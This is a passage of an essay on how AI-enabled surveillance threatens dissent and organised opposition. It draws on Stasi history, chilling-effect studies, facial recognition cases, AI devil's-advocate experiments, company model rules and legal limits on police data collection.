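In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and about 180,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people. Few states have assigned so many citizens to watch the rest. Yet following one person around the clock takes at least four officers, since a week has 168 hours and an officer might work 40 of them. If all 91,000 employees had done nothing else, they could have followed about 22,000 people, or about one East German in 750.

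Reading a person's messages takes less labour than following the person. If each person in such a country sent and received 10,000 words a day, an officer would need about 40 minutes to read one person's messages. One officer could read the messages of 12 people in an eight-hour day, so the state would need about 1.4 million officers, or fifteen times the Stasi's staff. A language model priced at 50 cents per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) could read the same messages for less than $2.50 per person per year, or about $40 million for the whole country. These figures are illustrative, but many governments could afford even ten times that amount.

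Some of this change happened before modern AI. Mobile phones reveal where their owners are, and over about a year from 2008, the American phone company Sprint used an automated system to give police its customers' locations some eight million times. Governments could therefore collect far more data than anyone had time to examine. The Argument describes AI as fundamentally different because it can analyse the data. It cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who expects governments to want even more data once software can transcribe and interpret it all.

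*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), an essay by Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney in Schneier on Security, makes a similar distinction. Computers have long been able to record people's movements, contacts and spending, but understanding their conversations used to require a human analyst. Schneier and Penney write that the FBI's monitoring in the 1950s now looks archaic.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how well such analysis works. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to analyse vast amounts of data, and can probably use it to map people's relationships, but do so almost entirely in secret.

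Automated analysis also produces many false alarms. Suppose a country of 16.4 million contains 10,000 people who are organising against the government, and software flags nine out of ten of them but also 1 per cent of everybody else. The police will have a list of 9,000 organisers and about 164,000 other people. If they need evidence for a fair trial, they will have to check the list by hand, and the software will save them much less work. They can skip the checking if they only want to frighten people, and send all 173,000 a warning.

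The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition, but this did not save the state. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces held back. Information was not enough once so many people had joined the opposition and the security forces had to decide whether to shoot. AI can replace the people who read letters and listen to calls, including some who might have lost their nerve, but somebody still has to make the arrests.

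### What fear does to people

A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they fear being watched or punished. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting. In "Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use" (2016), Penney compared views of 48 terrorism-related English Wikipedia articles, such as those on car bombs and the Taliban, before and after the news. Views fell by about 20 per cent, and the longer trend changed from rising to falling. The Boston Marathon bombing that April had presumably sent many people to these articles, so part of the drop may reflect fading interest, but the change in the longer trend is harder to explain that way.

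People were avoiding an encyclopedia, though nobody had ever threatened to punish them for reading it. A young person who doubts the majority's morality usually begins by reading, as Clarkson did.

Schneier's *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* cites an experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff. She reminded some of the roughly 250 Americans she had recruited online that the government might be monitoring them. Everyone then saw a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and said how willing they would be to respond to it. Among people who had received the reminder and thought such monitoring justified, those who believed they were in the minority were less willing to respond. Believing they were in the minority did not have this effect on people who thought the monitoring unjustified.

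So surveillance may silence convinced dissenters less than it silences the people who might have joined them later. In Granovetter's example, these are the people who act only after someone else has. However, Stoycheff measured only what people said they would do, and asked only about a foreign war.

The best evidence on lasting damage from surveillance comes from East Germany, where some Stasi district offices recruited many more informers than others. In "The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance" (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders, where people were otherwise much alike. They found that even after German reunification, people in the more heavily infiltrated counties trusted others less, had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed.

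Distrust makes it difficult to form even a small committee. Stasi informers were often colleagues or friends, and learning that a friend has betrayed you probably damages trust more than learning that software has read your messages. If AI replaced informers, it might therefore damage friendships less than the Stasi did. But the secret police would also know more, so dissenters who trusted one another might still be imprisoned.

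The main evidence on facial recognition comes from China. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues combined records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases of the software. Governments bought more of it after unrest. To test whether it worked, the researchers relied on the fact that people protest more in good weather. Good weather increased protests less where governments had bought more of the software. Those governments may also have hired more police or become stricter in other ways, so the software may not explain the whole difference. Many of the protests were also probably about wages or land rather than challenges to the majority's morality.

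A government can stop people organising while still letting them complain. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites and checked which ones the censors removed. They reported in 2013 that censors were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of the government than other posts, but quickly removed posts that might bring people together for any kind of joint action. This limited toleration would have been of little use to the committee of 1787, whose main business was to get thousands of people to sign the same petition.

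### Activists who expect to be watched

In 2026 Gina Romero, the United Nations expert on freedom of assembly and association, published a study prepared with Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, a law scholar at Queen Mary University of London. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, they gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 countries, all targets of digital surveillance. Some had censored themselves, avoided certain people or given up social media. Others had adapted by using encrypted messages, softening their language or working less visibly.

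Adapting helps a group survive, but a softer and less visible group is less likely to reach strangers. *ONE*'s readers complained about this when the magazine's lawyer made it cautious.

Romero (2026) argues in *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* that the damage surveillance does to organisations is easier to overlook than the damage it does to demonstrations. Activists in nearly every region told her they now assume someone is watching them. Members who suspect surveillance trust one another less, and the group gradually breaks up. This agrees with the findings from East Germany. However, Romero's evidence cannot show how common the problem is, because the study had no comparison group and people who had given up activism were probably harder to find and interview.

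In *Making Tangible the Long-Term Harm Linked to the Chilling Effects*, Rautenberg and Murray (2024) raise the slower danger that AI surveillance will push people towards the mainstream. Fewer people would then develop unusual views, so there might be no arrests or collapsing groups to observe. None of these studies has measured this effect. Penney's work on reading comes closest, but nobody knows what the people who avoided those articles would have come to think if they had read them.

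### Russian cameras and American meetings

In February 2026 a 15-year-old named Sonya wrote "Navalny", after the Russian opposition leader who had died in prison two years earlier, on a bus stop in southern Russia. In June a court sentenced her to 70 hours of compulsory labour. Yuri, a pensioner in Astrakhan, got three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. Global Voices attributes these cases to surveillance footage, but it is unclear whether software or a police officer recognised the offenders, so ordinary cameras without AI may have been enough.

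AI played a clearer part in Moscow, where the police used facial recognition to find people who had attended protests in 2021. Officers arrested Yevgeny Yesenov at his flat the day after a rally, and a court later sentenced him to four years. By 2023 the city had more than 220,000 video devices connected to one data centre. Crowds used to give protesters some safety because the police could not identify everyone in them. Facial recognition removes much of that safety and lets the police choose whom to arrest after the protest.

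Moving away may not help dissidents either. FIRE (2026), an American free speech organisation, reports that some outspoken Russians escaped notice under Stalin by moving to remote towns, but that cameras and biometric databases have largely ended this. It also reports that China sentenced a student to six years in prison for joining pro-democracy protests in Australia.

Harrison and Wisniak (2026) argue in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* that AI makes the persecution of exiles, which predates it, faster and easier to extend. Exiles have often preserved an alternative that their country had suppressed, but a government that can identify people at a meeting abroad can threaten their families at home. The claim that every reversal needs tolerated critics somewhere in the world would then be less comforting, because there might be no country where they are entirely safe.

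The American cases of 2026 relied more on older methods. The New Republic summarises a report in *Wired* that more than 100 federal agents infiltrated and monitored community meetings, marches and strikes during the protests against immigration enforcement in Minneapolis. They also used drones, number-plate readers, financial records and intercepted Signal chats. The need for this kind of labour limited the Stasi. Some of the American programmes began soon after the September 2001 attacks. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries more about AI combining the results, so that one system could connect a driver's movements with her social media posts and police records of a protest.

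Number-plate readers use a modest form of AI, software that reads the plates. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* describes a police department that searched such a system and gave an immigration protest as the reason. A list of cars parked near a protest is a fair substitute for a list of members, although it doesn't show what the drivers think.

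In July 2026 the city council of Costa Mesa, California, met to discuss its own Flock Safety plate readers. Before the meeting, a government intelligence centre sent the police a bulletin about it. *Cops Warned to Look for 'Suspicious Behavior' From People Opposing Flock* (Koebler, 2026) published extracts. The centre had found no specific and credible threat, but it told officers to look out for "unusual questions or behavior" and listed emotional confrontations, a large turnout and media presence as possible risks to public safety. FIRE quotes a passage in which the centre noted that most online comments opposed the cameras. Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI was used in the monitoring, and an official could have collected the comments using a web browser.

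FIRE fears that such bulletins will discourage people from speaking. This one can't have discouraged many people in July, since Koebler obtained it later through a freedom of information request and published it in October. Secret surveillance can frighten people only if they know about it or suspect it. A government therefore has a reason to reveal that it is watching if it wants to deter dissent, and a reason to keep quiet if it wants to arrest the organisers.

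### When surveillance makes people angry

Nearly 75 people questioned or criticised the plate readers at the Costa Mesa meeting, and one person, a former police chief, spoke in favour of them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Costa Mesa will keep Flock Safety cameras, renegoiate terms of city's contract* (2026). Residents had already heard that a former officer in the city had used the system to look up his wife and another woman. Some of the critics stayed until after midnight. The council voted 6 to 1 to keep the cameras, though it wanted to renegotiate the contract. One organiser said the defeat would only make people fight harder.

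Opponents of Flock's plate readers won in San Diego in November 2026, when the city council voted unanimously to withdraw the police's permission to use them, five months after a majority had voted to continue. KPBS reports that the vote came just after news that the police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation into their relationship. The police denied any misuse. Brin could fairly claim the vote as a success for citizens who keep watch on the police, although the cameras will stay up until the city and the company agree on how to remove them.

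Mob attacks on abolitionists in Northern cities won the movement supporters in much the same way. In both places, critics could also complain to a newspaper and vote. Most residents who objected to the plate readers already disliked them, so they only had to hear about an abuse and turn up to protest. A new moral minority has fewer such allies, and people may not object when the police watch a group they find repulsive.

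People have protested in China too, despite its cameras. On 24 November 2022 a fire killed ten people in a block of flats in Ürümqi, and many Chinese people blamed the government's Covid restrictions for slowing the rescue. Within days people protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, holding up blank sheets of paper to avoid writing anything illegal. The authorities had hardly any organisation to discover in advance. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions two weeks later, although it also had other reasons to, including the economic damage and the spread of the virus.

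The police then used phone data to find people who had been near the protests. Cao Zhixin, a young book editor in Beijing, had gone with friends to a vigil for the victims of the fire. She recorded a video asking people not to let her and her friends disappear, and her friends released it after the police took her away. The authorities let her out on bail four months later.

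## What could keep dissent alive among people who rely on AI?

Every abolitionist pamphlet would fit on a phone, and a language model can use them to write an argument tailored to whoever asks. If stored arguments can replace the people who believe them, AI is little threat to dissent, and a society can preserve its ability to reverse moral commitments by keeping good archives. Otherwise, it also needs some dissenters, with room to find one another and organise.

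### Does the critic have to mean it?

In *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that people can't do justice to an opposing view if they hear it only from their own teachers, who also refute it. They have to hear it from people who believe it and "do their very utmost" for it. Where an important truth has no opponents, he wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent. He regretted that modern education had no replacement for Socrates' dialogues, which he called a "contrivance" for showing people that they didn't understand their own opinions. An AI system that argues with its user might be such a contrivance, though Mill thought it foolish to do without real opponents when they were available.

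The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates in experiments that she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at computers, separated by partitions, and discussed how much money an injured person should get for pain and suffering. They all favoured less than $150,000. The messages they seemed to get from one another came from a script. Some participants learned that everyone agreed with them. Others learned that one person wanted a much larger award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments in both cases.

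Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) made a stricter comparison between sincere dissenters and devil's advocates. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while a confederate, playing one of these two parts, typed in objections from a script. Depending on the group, the other members knew that the devil's advocate agreed with her script, knew that she disagreed with it, or knew nothing about her opinion. Only the sincere dissenter led people to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate did no better when everybody knew she believed her own arguments.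 Nemeth explains this by saying that people engage differently with a role-player because they can't change the mind of somebody who is acting.

In both experiments, though, even the "sincere" dissenter was either a person reading from a script or just a script. The benefit came from the participants' belief that somebody meant the dissent. An AI devil's advocate can't easily produce that belief unless it pretends to be a person, and any benefit from pretending would presumably end when people found out.

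Other researchers are less pessimistic about assigned critics. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. But Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that a devil's advocate still reduces this bias, though by less. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey found that groups put less money into a failing choice when the members already disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. An assigned critic may therefore be more useful as an addition to real dissent than as a replacement for it.

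Researchers have also tried giving the role of dissenter to AI. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites a study by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' decisions under the right conditions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied how AI dissent affects a human dissenter in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". In some discussions, an AI system questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. Juniors were more satisfied in these discussions, and one said the AI made him feel less alone in standing out, much like the subjects who had an ally in Asch's experiments.

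In another version, the junior could also send the system private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors then contributed more but felt less safe. Seniors often discounted what the AI posted, and a junior whose idea they ignored had to watch without being able to say the idea was theirs. In most groups, with or without AI, the seniors got the decision they preferred.

Sincerity doesn't guarantee influence either. When the Catholic Church was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church listened to him and decided his argument was irrelevant.

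None of these experiments involved a moral commitment, but the history of abolition suggests a similar answer. Thomas Clarkson changed his mind after reading Anthony Benezet's book for the essay competition, a year after Benezet had died. Living Quakers then printed Clarkson's essay in English and gave him a committee to work with. Good archives can lead someone to dissent, but he will soon need other people.

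### Giving a model more values to draw on

Russo and colleagues found that the models they tested relied on a narrow set of values and often gave one verdict where people were split. They developed *Dynamic Moral Profiling* to widen the range by giving a model different values to judge by each time it answers.

1. They took the explanations people had given for their moral verdicts and counted how often each of 60 values came up, such as honesty, harmony or child welfare.
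2. They estimated how common each value was on a particular topic, starting from the overall counts and allowing each topic to differ moderately from them.
3. For each answer, they drew a few values at random, with the common ones more likely to come up, and gave each a weight. One draw might be half honesty, a third harmony and the rest convenience.
4. They added these values to the question and told the model to judge by them.

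If 32 people had judged a dilemma, a model judged it 32 times, using a different set of values each time. The average gap between the human and AI shares of "acceptable" verdicts was 8 percentage points with this method, compared with 22 in the best result without it. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The ten values the models mentioned most often made up 51.3 per cent of all the values they mentioned, down from 81.6 per cent but still well above the share for people's top ten. Drawing from six broad moral categories instead of the 60 values brought no improvement.

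Dynamic Moral Profiling preserves only arguments that people already make. Suppose one person in a thousand rejects slavery, and an advisor reproduces public opinion exactly. If a million people ask it about slavery, about a thousand will hear that it is wrong, but none would if it always gave the majority's verdict. Even this may be too hopeful, because Benjamin Lay's values were not unusual. He and the slaveholders both appealed to Christianity, so an advisor that sampled Christian values might not have concluded, as he did, that slavery was wrong.

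The method also leaves the user's answer to chance, and as Russo and colleagues acknowledge, people often read only one reply. A woman who asks whether her husband's threats are acceptable should not be told yes just because the model happened to draw an unusual set of values. Each answer could instead include several views, but this gives all of them some respectability, including those that rest on a false claim. An advisor could treat facts as settled and only moral questions as open, but somebody would have to decide which questions are factual and which are moral.

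### Assistants that adapt

Tomašev and colleagues were worried about personal assistants that pull people back towards their old values, and proposed weakening the pull when a person has fallen behind a changing world. In their model, the pull weakens faster the further the person's values are from those that best fit current conditions, and it recovers when the gap closes. If the gap stays the same, the pull settles at

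*g*₀ / (1 + *hd*²)

Here *g*₀ is the pull's normal strength, *d* is the size of the gap, and *h* is how strongly the pull reacts to the gap compared with how quickly it recovers. If *h* is 1, a gap of 1 halves the pull, and a gap of 3 cuts it to a tenth.

In a simulated moral upheaval, an assistant with a constant strong pull kept its user stuck near his old values, while an adaptive one let him move on. The adaptive assistant also had to update its picture of him faster, or the outdated picture would pull him back once he had adjusted. Tomašev and colleagues warn that updating too quickly might make people's values swing back and forth.

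The larger difficulty is that no assistant can observe which values best fit current conditions, so it would need a proxy. The easiest one to measure is what most people think, but an assistant that relied on it would have stopped supporting Lay's settled opinions exactly when his neighbours were putting the most pressure on him. It might be safer for an assistant to ask its users now and then whether they still hold an old opinion. This would help them change their minds without requiring the assistant to judge which way society ought to go, though they may find the questions tiresome.

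### What the companies have promised

Tomašev and colleagues also modelled a developer that builds the same fixed values into every assistant. In the model, distinct groups became more alike even when their members hardly influenced one another. The rules that companies write for their models could therefore affect dissent a good deal.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and keep its own opinions on them to itself. It should be willing to make the best case for views it doesn't hold, and should encourage people to think for themselves. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so and avoid false balance. Anthropic's web page for the document adds that the models' behaviour may not always match these aims and that some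 specialised models don't fully fit them.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) connects the document with the company's wish to keep control of AI from being "concentrated in the hands of a few". Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier edition, promised to answer sensitive questions without promoting any particular agenda. The rules listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include presenting perspectives "from any point of an opinion spectrum". That rule should help someone who already has an unpopular opinion and wants the best case for it.

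Rules like these do less for people who haven't yet thought of objecting, because both companies ask for balance mainly where people already disagree. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes a rule about fairly representing "significant viewpoints from reliable sources". In 1965, such a rule would have left out Frank Kameny, an unemployed astronomer, because psychiatrists were considered the reliable sources on homosexuality. A looser rule would have included him, but also many people who were wrong.

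Too much balance also does harm. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's example of a good answer to "Do Black lives matter?" is an unequivocal yes. An assistant that presented racial equality as one viewpoint among several would help segregationists become respectable again. But an assistant will be less help to future dissenters on any question its company treats as settled, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which questions are rightly settled and which ones dissenters may turn out to be right about.

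Critics have also objected to the values themselves. *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics* praises Anthropic's document but objects that it stresses the typical Western concerns of individual privacy, wellbeing and autonomy over building good communities. In an article in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany asks how Claude's loyalty to Anthropic will affect its help for researchers investigating the company. The same question applies to any dissenter who criticizes the AI industry.

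### More companies, or a model of one's own

A newspaper reader who dislikes one paper's opinions can buy another. People who rely on AI would have a similar choice if there were many competing advisors, but adding advisors changes little if they share the same priorities. The models that Huang and colleagues compared had nearly the same priorities.

When Russo and colleagues pooled ten models, the panel did little better than the best single one. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, helped more. It cut the gap for Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, from 41 points to 29. A little randomness therefore restored some of the missing variety, but a model that gives a different answer by chance is not a dissenter, since it may well give the usual answer next time.

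*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, offer more independence. The developer can't withdraw a copy that someone already has or see what its owner asks it. A group with an unpopular view could also train its copy further on its own writings. Open-weight models therefore preserve arguments and some room to organise in private. However, the group's copy would still start from what the original developer taught it, and most people will probably use whatever assistant comes with their phone.

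The main objection to open-weight models is that anyone can remove their safeguards, including people who want help with fraud or weapons. A secret police force can also run one without a company monitoring its use. And if every group trained an advisor to share its outlook, each group could become surer of its mistakes. Variety would help most in the texts and people that models learn from, as long as users of different models have enough contact for somebody to notice that the answers disagree.

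### Keeping the names secret

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, went to court to drive the NAACP out of the state, and a judge ordered it to hand over the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP identified its officers and employees but refused to name ordinary members, and the judge fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the organisation. Members whose names had come out before had lost jobs and received threats, so forced disclosure was likely to stop people from joining. Private citizens would do most of the punishing, but the Court held that this made no difference because they could do so only after the state had exposed the members.

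This ruling gave limited protection to people and their ability to organise. Alabama's courts still kept the NAACP out of the state for another six years. The ruling also limits what a government can force a group to reveal, but software can now assemble a rough membership list from number plates, phone locations and faces without any disclosure from the group.

Secrecy also protects groups that threaten others. In 1928 the court let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership lists, and in its 1958 Alabama ruling it said that case was different because of the Klan's violence. This is close to Popper's limit on tolerance. The protection that kept a Black teacher in Alabama from losing her job can also hide the donations of the very rich. In 2021 the court relied on the Alabama ruling to stop California from collecting the names of charities' major donors, in a case brought by a conservative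 foundation. Critics said this would help rich people buy influence anonymously.

### Limiting what the police can collect

The European Union's AI Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with three exceptions. They may use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They need permission from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser, and the Act doesn't apply to national security.

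Hungary tested these limits in March 2025, when its parliament banned Pride marches and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify and fine attendees. The Act's exceptions do not include attending a banned march. But the Hungarian police send photographs to a central office for comparison, and lawyers disagreed about whether this counted as live recognition. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not fine them. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than the Act did, and a group of fifty would not have had that protection.

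The usual objection to such limits is that some criminals will escape. The exceptions are meant to answer that objection, but they also give the police a reason to install the cameras. Once the cameras are there, a later government only needs to change the rules.

In the United States, the police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without one. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bill pending in Congress with sponsors from both parties, would largely stop this. Agents would also need a warrant, with exceptions such as emergencies, to search for Americans' messages among those that intelligence agencies collect while watching foreigners. Officials object that warrants would slow urgent investigations. A similar warrant rule failed in the House of Representatives in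 April 2024 by a vote of 212 to 212. The bill would make it harder to build a list of dissenters from purchased data, but it would not stop undercover agents from attending their meetings.

### When the supplier refuses

Repression has always needed people to carry it out, and sometimes they refuse. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse likewise when someone asks it to help with an illegitimate seizure of power. According to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*, Anthropic's rules from 12 November 2026 also forbid customers from using Claude to track people without their consent or to decide whom to investigate, arrest or charge. A company can enforce such rules only by monitoring its customers, which is also a kind of surveillance.

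A dispute with the US defence department in early 2026 showed how hard it is to hold a government to such limits. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its head, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which could take scattered records that the government may legally buy and combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department replied that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how to use the tools they pay for. This is a serious objection, since voters can't remove a company's managers, and a different company might refuse to help enforce laws that protect minorities.

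On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate order that kept the company out of defence contracts.

The department found another supplier without waiting for the courts. Within hours of the president's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, and it added more explicit wording a few days later, after public criticism.
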